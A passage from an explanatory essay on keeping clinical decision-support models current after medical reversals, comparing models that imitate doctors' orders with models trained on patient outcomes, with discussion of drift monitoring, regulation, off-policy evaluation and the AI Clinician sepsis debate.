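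Subasri and colleagues then simulated updating the model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating when the test signalled a shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings used an interval of 120 days and the previous 60 days of records, and training on longer periods made the results worse. They report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. That is hard to believe, because an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to score 0.56 or less, yet the same kind of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the patient groups they describe. The figure may be a misprint. An improvement is plausible, but its size is unknown.

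An imitation model could follow such a schedule more easily, because the hospital has a record of each doctor's order immediately. In the dexamethasone example, doctors who decide for themselves go from treating 8% of ventilated patients to treating 80%. If the model is trained on the most recent 60 days of records, its top suggestion switches to treatment once at least 35 of those days reflect the new practice. With updates every 120 days, the switch comes between five weeks and about five months after the announcement. It takes a year if the hospital instead retrains every June on all its records.

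However, a monitor of this kind would not reliably trigger the update. An unchanged model's predictions depend only on the patients who arrive, and a trial result does not change who arrives, so the test detects no change. If the inputs include recent treatments or tests, as with the D-dimer counts in Toronto, the monitor can raise an alarm, but only after doctors have changed what they order.

When an alarm sounds, somebody has to work out what caused it. In *dashi*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) present free software for finding changes in data and apply it to 2.6 million emergency calls in the Valencia region of Spain. The software found an abrupt break at the end of 2014, which they traced to new protocols and a new storage system, and a smaller one in March 2020, whose cause they had yet to discover. Davis and colleagues noted in 2022 that a statistical test can pick up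 differences too small to be clinically important, so many alarms will not matter to patients.

Hospitals can instead monitor how often doctors agree with the model. As before, let f be the share of decisions in which doctors follow the model whatever they would have chosen alone, and let s be the share of the remaining decisions that have moved to a new treatment. The rate of agreement is then:

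1 − (1 − f) × s

When nobody follows the model and every doctor switches, agreement drops to zero and the problem is obvious. Agreement drops only to 80% at f = 0.8, and to 95% at f = 0.95. The drop is therefore smallest where an outdated suggestion affects the most patients. It is almost invisible if the hospital looks only at average agreement across everything the model suggests. For a treatment that makes up one in 200 decisions, that average would fall by 0.1 percentage points at f = 0.8.

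Agreement is more useful when the hospital counts it for each suggestion separately. If doctors used to reject a suggestion one time in fifty and now reject it one time in five, a pharmacist could ask them why. Managers may instead see a low acceptance rate as a reason to change the tool so that doctors use it more. Khan, Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance*, tracked how often clinicians used a tool for diagnosing clots in the lung, and set out to see whether modifying it would raise that rate. That is sensible when the tool's advice is right and the tool is just annoying to use. But after a medical practice has been reversed, a falling rate may be the only sign that doctors know something the model does not reflect.

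A model can also get worse without a drop in its overall accuracy score. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis over several years. At one hospital, the AUC and the frequency of the three conditions stayed about the same, but false alarms rose for all three, probably because staff were recording more observations per patient.

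A person who reads new guidelines can notice a reversed recommendation without waiting for the data to change. Davis, Embí and Matheny recommend that a team of clinicians and technical staff watch for upcoming changes in guidance and software, and revise the affected models before they fail. *Clinically credible MRI radiogenomics in adult-type diffuse gliomas*, a paper on brain tumours, similarly advises developers to monitor revised diagnostic criteria as well as drift in the data. This takes expert time, and the team needs an up-to-date list of which model depends on which recommendation. For a model with 1,000 possible orders, that list would be long. The team would also miss changes that guidelines are slow to reflect, such as rising resistance in one city.

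| What the hospital watches | A trial overturns a treatment, and doctors switch | The same trial, but doctors follow the model | A new software version changes the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | alarm only if treatments or tests are inputs | no alarm | alarm |
| Agreement with each suggestion | alarm | weak alarm or none | probably an alarm |
| New guidelines | alarm | alarm | alarm only if staff also track software |

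### Before there are new examples

On the day a reversal is announced, a hospital has no records of the new practice on which to retrain its model. Davis, Embí and Matheny acknowledge that teams cannot correct for some changes until enough new data accumulate. Developers can still act before then, but each method works only for some kinds of change.

One person who has read a trial can use an override rule to correct an imitation model's recommendations before any colleague has changed a prescription. On the day the RECOVERY trial announced its dexamethasone results, a hospital pharmacist could have written a rule that put the drug at the top of the list for every Covid-19 patient on oxygen or a ventilator, whatever probability the model gave it. The rule would have applied from the next patient onwards.

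The rule has to be exact, because one written for all Covid-19 inpatients would have included those who needed no oxygen. It also changes only the suggestion it covers. After NICE-SUGAR, a model with a rule that raised the blood sugar target might still have suggested other practices from the years of tight control, such as very frequent blood tests.

Hand-written rules go out of date too, as the race adjustment for kidney estimates and the quality measure for tight glucose control did. A model trained on four-year-old records matched doctors' decisions better than Stanford's order sets did. In *Modular Clinical Decision Support Networks (MoDN)*, Trottet, Vogels and colleagues (2023) expect rule-based tools, because of their fixed logic, to perform inconsistently as the diseases in a region change.

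If rules go out of date as fast as the Spanish guideline recommendations, 8% of which did so within a year, a hospital with 200 rules would have to revise about 16 in the first year. Each rule therefore needs an owner and a review date, especially if it is temporary, such as one that rations intravenous fluids after a factory floods. Deleting that rule may not end its effect, because a model retrained while it was in force will have learned rationing from the records.

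**New labels on old records.** Developers can also replace the decisions recorded in old cases with the ones current guidance recommends. In the dexamethasone example, the hospital had 1,000 ventilated patients before the announcement and gave the drug to 80 of them. Relabelling the other 920 would raise the model's probability of treatment from 0.08 to nearly 1.

That is too high, because doctors presumably had a good reason not to give the drug to some of the 20 patients in 100 they left untreated after the announcement. Relabelling by a simple rule erases such exceptions. It also works only if the old records contain whatever the new rule depends on, and old gonorrhoea records, for example, rarely show whether the infection was resistant.

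Barrett and Turner (2025), in *Consideration for Assessing Data/Models/Tools Expiration*, discuss old data in drug development, where companies use past patient records to simulate trials. They argue that records which no longer reflect the standard of care can expire for one purpose and remain useful for another. They also cite the European Medicines Agency's principle that nobody should alter or delete data once entered, only add information that supersedes it. The same approach would suit a hospital, whose intensive-care records from 2008 have expired as examples of how to give insulin but may still be good examples of how to choose an antibiotic. If the developer relabels a record and keeps the old label beside the new one, the old label can be restored if the new guidance turns out to be wrong.

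**New examples.** If a drug did not exist when the model was trained, developers would have to add it to the model's list of possible orders and then find examples of its use. Clinicians could write imaginary cases, much as one team did with exam questions for a language model. But they would probably write typical cases, so the model would learn little about unusual patients.

Hospitals that took part in a trial already have real examples of the new treatment, such as the records of patients whom RECOVERY assigned to dexamethasone. A developer could train on the treated patients from the groups that benefited and leave out those who needed no oxygen. The developer would use the trial's conclusion to choose the examples, but the model would still learn only from decisions.

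Trottet and colleagues tested a design that makes additions easier. Their network has a separate small module for each question a clinician might ask and for each diagnosis. When a clinic acquires a new test, its developers can train a module for that test and leave the others as they were. The researchers used records of 3,192 children with fever in Tanzania, and simulated a new clinic by deleting some of the questions from a larger set of records. When the old and new sites had only 60% of the questions in common, a model that combined modules from 2,068 patients at the old site with modules from 516 at the new one did as well as a model trained on both sets together.

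This matters for approval as well as accuracy, because retraining a whole model invalidates the version a regulator has assessed. But the experiment added new information about patients and left the rest of the model unchanged. After a reversal, the existing modules themselves are wrong.

Fernández-Narro and colleagues recommend in *dashi* that hospitals urgently review a model after a sudden change and, if necessary, restrict its use until they know it is safe. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when its performance falls outside preset limits. It also advises judging a system by patient outcomes as well as by agreement with past decisions.

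Switching off an entire tool because one suggestion in a thousand is wrong deprives doctors of the other 999. Hiding only the wrong suggestion has almost no downside and takes effect at once. Doctors then make that decision as they would have without the model, so the model no longer keeps them from changing their practice, but this doesn't help a doctor who hasn't heard about the new evidence.

### Keeping some records free of the model's influence

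These methods depend on somebody noticing the change. To detect changes that nobody announces, a hospital needs decisions that the model did not influence. It could withhold the model's suggestions for a random 5% of eligible patients. Comparing these cases with the rest would also show how much doctors rely on the suggestions.

Training only on the holdout cases would break the feedback loop. Every doctor who had learned of the new treatment would use it in those cases, so if most doctors had learned of it, the next version of the model would recommend it.

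A holdout provides fewer training records. With 100 cases a month, a 5% holdout contains only five. In the window formula, with p = 0.5 and a drift of one point a month, the best window grows from 3.7 months to 10, and the typical error from about 3 points to about 9. That error is small enough to detect that a practice has reversed, but too large to tell whether doctors choose a drug for 50% or 55% of patients. For a decision that comes up 40 times a year, the holdout would contain two cases a year, too few to be useful.

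Withholding a good tool also means worse decisions for some patients. In the earlier made-up example, doctors alone were right for 90 patients in 100 and the up-to-date model was right for all 100. Withholding the model from 5% of patients would add one wrong decision for every 200 patients overall. An ethics committee might accept that for a choice between two similar blood pressure pills but refuse it for sepsis.

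One method that lets everyone keep the tool is to ask doctors to enter their own choice before the suggestion appears. The hospital then gets a decision uninfluenced by the model for every patient, but doctors have to do extra work, and busy ones may type anything to make the suggestion appear. Developers can also run a new version silently for some weeks before they show it to anyone, as *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends. If the hospital isn't already using an earlier version, the records from those weeks are also free of the model's influence.

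None of these records is fully independent of the model. A doctor who saw its advice on Monday will remember it on Tuesday, when the tool is withheld. Junior doctors who trained with the tool may have no other habits to fall back on. Withholding it from whole wards would reduce this problem but would leave few groups to compare. Holdout cases also include any mistakes the doctors make. Cases from American intensive-care units in the years after NICE-SUGAR would have taught a model to continue tight glucose control.

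### What regulators require

A hospital or manufacturer that wants to make these corrections may need a regulator's permission, or at least a plan the regulator has approved. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorized more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing such devices. Manufacturers generally lock a model once it is on the market. A gradual decline in its performance after that is not a reportable event, so it will not appear in the FDA's database of adverse events.

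The FDA has made imitation models easier to update by accepting predetermined change control plans. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and what benefits and risks they expect. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The guidance is not legally binding. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, an authorized plan doesn't permit a model to learn on its own or the manufacturer to give it a new use.

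*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the developers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained it under such a plan, which the FDA had authorized with the original device. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, and the developers checked that it was no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

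Those are sensible safeguards against bad updates, but they could also block a good update to an imitation model after medical guidance is reversed. If the test measures agreement with doctors' past decisions, a model that has learned the new treatment will score lower than the version it replaces. A plan for such a model would have to specify in advance that the test cases change when the guidance does.

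The FDA never reviews some models because American law excludes certain software from the definition of a medical device, including some tools whose reasoning a doctor can check. The FDA's authority over an order-suggestion model might therefore depend on how the model presents its advice.

In the European Union, retraining can count as a significant change that requires a new assessment. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), which describes the position as of 26 August 2026, reports that the cost and paperwork of reassessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that doesn't change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to allow change control plans for medical devices, but the proposal was still going through the legislative process. The plans would cover only changes that the manufacturer can anticipate when applying.

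The EU's separate AI Act already has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. In July 2026, lawmakers postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which apply to many medical devices, until August 2028. Hospitals that build models for their own use face fewer requirements, as long as no equivalent product is on sale.

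Neither American nor European rules appear to require an update when guidance changes and the model does not. American plans set out which changes a manufacturer may make, and making none of them does not breach the plan. European law comes closer, because manufacturers must collect data on a device's safety and performance for as long as it is in use and keep their assessment of its benefits and risks up to date. A trial as clear as NICE-SUGAR ought to change that assessment. But *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European authorities stress monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline. A manufacturer might reasonably think it enough to show that doctors still accept the tool's advice.

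A manufacturer could write guideline changes into its plan, for example by committing to replace a blood pressure threshold within 60 days of a new national guideline. That seems specific enough, though the regulator would have to agree. But no manufacturer could have written such a commitment for sofosbuvir before the drug existed. Freyer and colleagues note that American manufacturers have found their plans can be only as flexible as the regulator will accept.

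For now, a hospital that buys a model has to protect itself. Its contract can require the vendor to report which guidelines the model's suggestions depend on and to correct those suggestions by a deadline. If the licence forbids the hospital from retraining the model, the hospital should at least make sure it can hide a suggestion as soon as new evidence contradicts it.

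## Learning from outcomes instead of decisions

An imitation model can only catch up with doctors, however often a hospital retrains it. Under the argument's third premise, doctors learn from what happens to patients, and developers can give a model the same information by training it on outcome labels. Such a model could in principle recommend the better treatment while most doctors still prescribe the worse one, but only when the records contain a fair comparison of the two, which they often don't.

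### Training on results

An imitation model estimates p(a | x), the probability that doctors choose treatment a for patient x. An outcome-trained model estimates E[y | x, a], the average result y for such patients after treatment a. If y is 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who doesn't, this average is the recovery rate. A common way to train the model is to make its squared errors as small as possible:

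(1/n) × Σ (y_i − f_θ(x_i, a_i))²

Here f_θ is the model's prediction, and the treatment is now one of its inputs. To recommend a treatment, the software runs the model on the same patient once with each option and picks the one with the best predicted result.

Such a model can contradict the experts. In the earlier example, it would recommend drug B because more patients recovered on it, even though most doctors chose A. It is hard to tell whether the doctors are choosing badly or know something about their patients that isn't in the records.

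### Sicker patients get different treatment

A medical record shows what happened after the treatment a patient received, but nobody can observe what would have happened after a different one. Comparing patients who received different treatments can mislead, because doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient is.

In *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018) describe records in which asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients from death. Hospitals had treated the asthma patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A model trained to predict deaths from those records would class asthma patients as low risk, and a hospital that relied on it might withhold the care that had kept them alive.

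In a made-up case, 1,000 patients have the same disease, half of them mildly and half severely. Doctors mostly give drug A to the mild cases and drug B to the severe ones, and nobody prescribes drug C.

| Patients | Survived on drug A | Survived on drug B | Survived on drug C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild | 360 of 400 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | no data |
| 500 severe | 50 of 100 (50%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | no data |
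| All 1,000 | 410 of 500 (82%) | 335 of 500 (67%) | no data |

Drug B is better for both kinds of patient, but its overall survival rate is 15 points lower because most of the people who took it were severely ill.

The usual correction counts each patient 1/e times, where e is the probability that a similar patient receives the same drug. Doctors gave A to one severe patient in five, so each of the 50 severe survivors on A counts five times, which makes 250. Each of the 360 mild survivors on A counts 1.25 times, which makes 450. The total is 700, so an estimated 70% of all 1,000 patients would survive on A. The same calculation for B gives 77.5%.

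An imitation model estimates this probability e, so a model of doctors' decisions can help show which of those decisions were good. But the correction needs a record of who was severely ill. Without one, the developer sees only the bottom row of the table, no matter how many patients the data include.

### A guideline checked against ten years of records

In *Use of Machine Learning to Assess the Management* (Jones, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the infectious-disease physician Sanjat Kanjilal applied this method to bladder infections in women to test whether the 2011 American treatment guidelines still held. The guidelines recommend nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole or fosfomycin first, and reserve fluoroquinolones because they breed resistant bacteria and can have serious side effects. This advice was based on a small number of studies, many of them decades old,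 and the strains of bacteria in circulation had probably changed since those studies were done.

The team used insurance claims for 57,585 infections in and around Philadelphia from 2012 to 2021. Doctors had prescribed a first-choice drug for 61% of them, a fluoroquinolone for 37% and a β-lactam, a relative of penicillin, for 2%. The women on fluoroquinolones were on average eight years older than those on first-choice drugs, and more of them had high blood pressure (45% against 31%). To correct for such differences, the team trained models to predict which type of drug each woman would get, and weighted the outcomes using those predictions.

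After weighting, women on first-choice drugs were 1.8 percentage points less likely to need another visit for infection within 30 days than women on fluoroquinolones, and 6.4 points less likely than women on β-lactams. They also had slightly fewer kidney injuries than the fluoroquinolone group and slightly more skin reactions.

The team checked the method on hernias, fractures and benign breast lumps, which antibiotics shouldn't affect. If one group had been frailer, it would probably have had more of these too, but the rates were the same. This is a good check, though it could miss a difference specific to infections. For example, a doctor who remembers that a woman's last infection was resistant may choose a fluoroquinolone for her, and she is also more likely to come back. That would make fluoroquinolones look worse than they are. The result surprised the team, since doctors generally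 consider fluoroquinolones at least as effective.

Doctors chose a fluoroquinolone for 51% of the infections in the study from 2012 to 2014, and for 25% from 2018 to 2021. An imitation model trained on the early years would have suggested a fluoroquinolone for the average patient, at least a year after the guideline advised against it. The outcomes favoured the guideline, but the study pooled the whole decade, so it doesn't prove that the first-choice drugs already did better in 2012.

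Jones and colleagues repeated the analysis using more than 130,000 features that software extracted automatically from the claims, instead of 245 features based on doctors' knowledge, and got similar results. Kanjilal told a JAMA editor that he hopes this will let hospitals "constantly update the results as new data accrue" (ContagionLive, 2025).

### Patients nobody tested

Some outcomes are recorded only if a doctor tests for them. Doctors usually measure troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, only when they suspect a heart attack. Ghassemi and colleagues warn that a model that ignores this will predict too many heart attacks in a hospital that tests more freely.

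Mullainathan and Obermeyer avoided the problem by training a model to predict the results of heart tests instead of doctors' decisions to order them. Their 2019 working paper, *Diagnosing Physician Error*, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2022, covers 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors sent 2.9% of the patients for a stress test or for catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads a tube into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage. Of those tested, 14.6% went on to receive a stent or bypass surgery, which the study counts as a positive test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer gave the model 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived, and examined its predictions for patients it had not been trained on.

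Among tested patients, the model separated high risk from low risk well. Tests were positive for 1% of patients in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk and 55% in the highest tenth. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at about $90,000 per year of life saved, but it cost $1.35 million per year of life saved in the lowest-risk fifth and $46,000 in the highest. An estimated 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common cutoff for cost-effectiveness.

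The untested patients were harder to judge. Even in the highest-risk group, doctors had tested only 38%. If the model were right about the rest, testing them would have produced 2,738 positive results, ten times the 266 that doctors found in that part of the data. The researchers considered this implausible. Doctors had information the model lacked, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Adding ECGs for the patients who had them lowered the predicted risk of every one of the highest-risk untested patients. A hospital that trained a model on tested patients and followed its advice for everyone would therefore have ordered far too many tests.

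Mullainathan and Obermeyer then looked at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. Under clinical rules, doctors should consider testing when the 30-day risk of a serious heart problem is above 2%. In the two groups with the highest predicted risk, which made up less than 1% of the untested, 8.3% died or had such a problem. Because doctors might have recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail to treat, the researchers then excluded everyone who had received an ECG, a cheap test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among the high-risk patients who remained, the figure was still 4.3%.

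The strongest evidence comes from a natural experiment. Some emergency department shifts sent more patients for testing than others, and patients don't choose which shift they arrive on. For patients as a whole, arriving on a high-testing shift made no difference to health. For high-risk patients, it lowered the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or a third. High-testing shifts might also have differed in other ways, but then low-risk patients should have benefited too, and they didn't.

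By one estimate, ideal testing would mean 47% fewer tests, and 29% of the tests done would go to people whom doctors currently don't test. A model trained to imitate doctors could not have found these people. A simple formula with 49 variables best predicted the doctors' choices, while predicting the actual test results took 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, and a model of their decisions would reproduce that error. For most high-risk patients it would suggest no test, because doctors usually ordered none.

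Even in this study, the outcome label partly reflects a decision. A positive test means that a cardiologist chose to treat, so if the criteria for stents changed, the meaning of the label would change too. The evidence on untested patients avoids this weakness because it relies on deaths and later heart problems.

### Treatments nobody tried

The records have no data to fill the column for drug C. Even a recommended drug can have too little data. Fosfomycin is on the 2011 list of first choices for bladder infections, but doctors in the Philadelphia data prescribed it so rarely that Jones and colleagues had to leave it out. They also excluded patients whose chance of getting a particular type of drug was below 5% or above 95%, because there was hardly anybody to compare them with.

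A program trained on outcomes can go badly wrong when it must recommend treatments that its data barely cover. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a program to choose treatments for sepsis, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many still die. The data contained almost no patients that ill who went untreated, so the program favoured an option with no recorded deaths over one with many. They advise developers to stick to treatments that doctors have actually used, because records cannot reveal a better treatment that nobody has tried.

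Laboratory tests are a partial exception. A laboratory can test the bacteria from one urine sample against several antibiotics, including drugs the patient never took, and record which ones stop them. Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues (2020) trained models on such results in *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship*. For 3,629 patients treated between 2014 and 2016, the algorithm would have cut the use of second-choice antibiotics by 67%, according to HealthDay (2020). That figure comes from old records, not from doctors using the tool, and a drug that works in a dish can still fail in a patient. Few other areas of medicine have a comparable test; for example, no laboratory can show how a stroke patient who wore compression stockings would have fared without them.

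### Judging a new policy from old records

Suppose a developer has a model that recommends treatments and wants to know how patients would fare if doctors followed it. Trying it on patients first would be reckless. Off-policy evaluation estimates the answer from old records, in which doctors decided by their own rules. The usual method extends the weighting used for drugs A and B to a whole series of decisions:

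estimated value = (1/N) × Σ w_n × R_n

R_n is the result for patient n, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death. The weight w_n is the product of one ratio for each decision in the patient's stay. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy makes the recorded choice divided by the probability that doctors made it. If the new policy would never have made one of those choices, the weight is zero and the patient's result is not counted.

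Long stays therefore cause trouble. Gottesman and colleagues divided intensive-care stays into four-hour periods, with a treatment decision in each, and the average stay had 13 of them. Suppose the new policy always recommends a single treatment and that the doctors' choice matches it with the same probability each time. The expected number of usable patients among the 3,855 in their test data is then:

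| Chance of a match at each decision | Stays that match throughout | Usable patients out of 3,855 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51% | about 1,980 |
| 80% | 5.5% | about 210 |
| 70% | 1% | about 37 |
| 50% | 0.01% | fewer than one |

The trained policy left an average of 25 usable patients. Those patients were also unusual, because they had stayed for fewer than four periods on average. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice left only 167 usable patients.

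With so few patients, a terrible policy can look excellent. One of the estimates ranked never giving fluids or blood pressure drugs as the best policy, because the only stays that matched it belonged to patients who had needed neither, and most of them survived. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the same example as a reason not to use such estimates in sepsis at all.

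A simpler check, plotting death rates against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given, is no more reliable. Some researchers take it as a good sign if deaths are lowest where the two doses agree, but Gottesman and colleagues got a similar curve for a policy that chose doses at random, mainly because sicker patients get larger doses.

Off-policy evaluation works best for policies close to what doctors already do. It is much weaker for a medical reversal, in which doctors stop doing something they do for nearly everyone. The bladder infection study was more reliable because it evaluated a single decision per patient, and thousands of women had received each of the two main types of drug.

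### The sepsis model of 2018

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, presented the best-known attempt to learn treatment from outcomes in 2018. The program, called the AI Clinician, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the series of actions that leads to the highest total reward. Here the reward was survival for 90 days. The program sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours. According to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the team used the records of 96,000 American patients, some to train the program and the rest to test it. On average, the program recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors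 had given.

Critics soon objected that the evidence for these recommendations came from off-policy evaluation. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built a similar system. In most of their runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' decisions. They also showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours, and questioned waiting four hours between decisions.

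Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that Jeter's team had used a different model and only 5,366 patients. They argued that the no-drug policy scored well because the estimate counted only the healthiest patients, and that their own policy could not have benefited in the same way because it prescribed more vasopressor than doctors did. They are right about the no-drug policy, but its score shows that the method can rate a policy highly even if it would kill people, which makes a high score for any other policy less convincing. Several of the AI Clinician's creators had co-written Gottesman's paper, so they knew of the problem.

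As a safeguard, according to the reply, the program did not recommend treatments that doctors almost never gave. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. That is reassuring about safety, but if doctors agreed with the program as rarely as 5% of the time, few patients would have been treated as it advised throughout their stay. The authors themselves wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

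Researchers planned to test the AI Clinician in British hospitals, according to *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. Eight years later, the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) still says that such systems need testing on new patients before hospitals use them, and notes a lack of studies showing better results for patients. Like the AI Clinician, the sepsis policies in *Smart Imitator* (2025), a method for learning from imperfect clinical decisions, recommend more vasopressor than doctors gave. Its developers cite clinical trials in support, which are stronger evidence than agreement between two programs that learned from old records.

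Some research now examines how doctors use the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. They judged its advice better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical-care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have been right only 31.8% of the time. So these physicians did not always follow the advice, at least in an experiment where they presumably had time to think.

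### Trials inside routine care

Randomisation removes most of these obstacles. When a drug is assigned at random, the patients who get it and those who don't are equally ill on average, including in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers set the probability e, so they don't have to estimate it. A trial can also include a treatment that no doctor has used before.

A trial can also run inside ordinary care. The RECOVERY trial recruited Covid-19 patients on British hospital wards, kept paperwork short, and used routine health records to follow them. It began in March 2020 and produced its result on dexamethasone by mid-June.

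Few questions can be settled that fast. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 240 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as dexamethasone's for patients on ventilators. To detect a difference as small as the one between tight and looser glucose control in NICE-SUGAR, it needs about 4,500 in each group. A hospital with 500 suitable patients a year would take 18 years to recruit both groups, while fifty such hospitals would take about four months. Trials also take longer when the outcome is slow to appear, as in stroke prevention.

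Routine records make trials cheaper because hospitals already note deaths and readmissions, but staff still have to find suitable patients and explain the trial to them. Records also contain little about pain or how well somebody walks a year later. Consent limits trials too, because patients can refuse, and someone else must decide for a sedated patient on a ventilator. Doctors who are sure that a treatment works may also be unwilling to have patients randomly assigned to go without it, so the most firmly established practices can be the hardest to test.

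Trials will never cover every decision. Ghassemi and colleagues cite estimates that randomised trials support only 10–20% of treatments, and the Pennsylvania model alone chooses among 1,000 orders.

A decision-support tool could help by running experiments itself. When two drugs have similar predicted results, it could choose at random which to list first, and the hospital could compare what happens to the patients, who would need the same protection as in any other trial. If only one doctor in five follows the suggestion, the difference in outcomes between the groups shrinks to a fifth, so the trial needs 25 times as many patients. For an effect the size of NICE-SUGAR's, that is more than 110,000 in each group. A chain of hospitals might be able to enroll that many for a common decision, but a single hospital could not.

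### Outcome-trained models age too

Outcome-trained models can go out of date just as imitation models do, because a treatment's effect depends on conditions that change. For example, using antibiotics breeds resistance. Kanjilal, Jeong and colleagues (2022) set out to measure this effect from health records in *Estimating the impact of antibiotic exposure on antibiotic resistance in uncomplicated UTI*. A model that learned how well an antibiotic worked and then recommended it to more patients could help make its own estimate wrong.

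Suppose the failure rate of one antibiotic rises steadily from 4% to 12% over ten years, while that of another stays at 9%. A model trained on all ten years estimates 8% for the first drug and recommends it, although by the tenth year it fails more often than the second. A model trained on only the last two years estimates about 11% and recommends the second drug, but it has a fifth as many patients to learn from.

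The objection is right about models that are never updated. But regular retraining helps a model trained on outcomes more than one trained on decisions, because it can adjust before doctors change what they prescribe. If a clinic treats 100 patients a month with a drug and the failure rate jumps from 2% to 8%, it should see about eight failures in a month instead of two, which would almost never happen by chance. Retraining can pick up this change while every doctor still prescribes the drug. However, the failures must be recorded, and patients who go elsewhere when a treatment fails look like successes in the data.

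Seeing that one drug has become worse also doesn't show that another is better. To compare them, some patients must still be getting the other drug. A model that steers every patient to one drug removes that comparison, and, as with self-fulfilling predictions, the problem may not be visible in its records.

### What outcome records could have caught

The changes in practice described earlier differ in how much a model could have learned from outcome records before doctors changed.

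| Change in practice | Could outcome records have shown it first? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant gonorrhoea, 2007 | probably | cures turned into failures, if clinics recorded them |
| Fluoroquinolones for bladder infections | probably | doctors used the alternatives in large numbers |
| Tight glucose control, 2009 | unlikely | the difference was small, and sicker patients tend to have higher blood sugar |
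| Dexamethasone for Covid-19, 2020 | doubtful | few patients received it, perhaps for unusual reasons |
| Sofosbuvir, 2013 | no | nobody outside trials had taken it |

The table suggests a sensible way to combine imitation with learning from outcomes. An imitation model can supply a list of treatments that doctors consider reasonable for a patient, which keeps a program from recommending something nobody has tried. The program can then use outcome records to reorder the list, most reliably where doctors disagree and many patients have had each treatment. Gottesman and colleagues describe the aim as helping clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

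Learning from outcomes would correct some bad habits sooner than imitation alone, but the model could still recommend only treatments that doctors already use. Before it can recommend a treatment that a hospital's doctors have never given, or drop one that they give to everybody, some patients have to be treated differently. Unless those patients are chosen at random, the model's developers will have to work out afterwards whether the treatment or the doctors' choice of patients caused any difference in outcomes.
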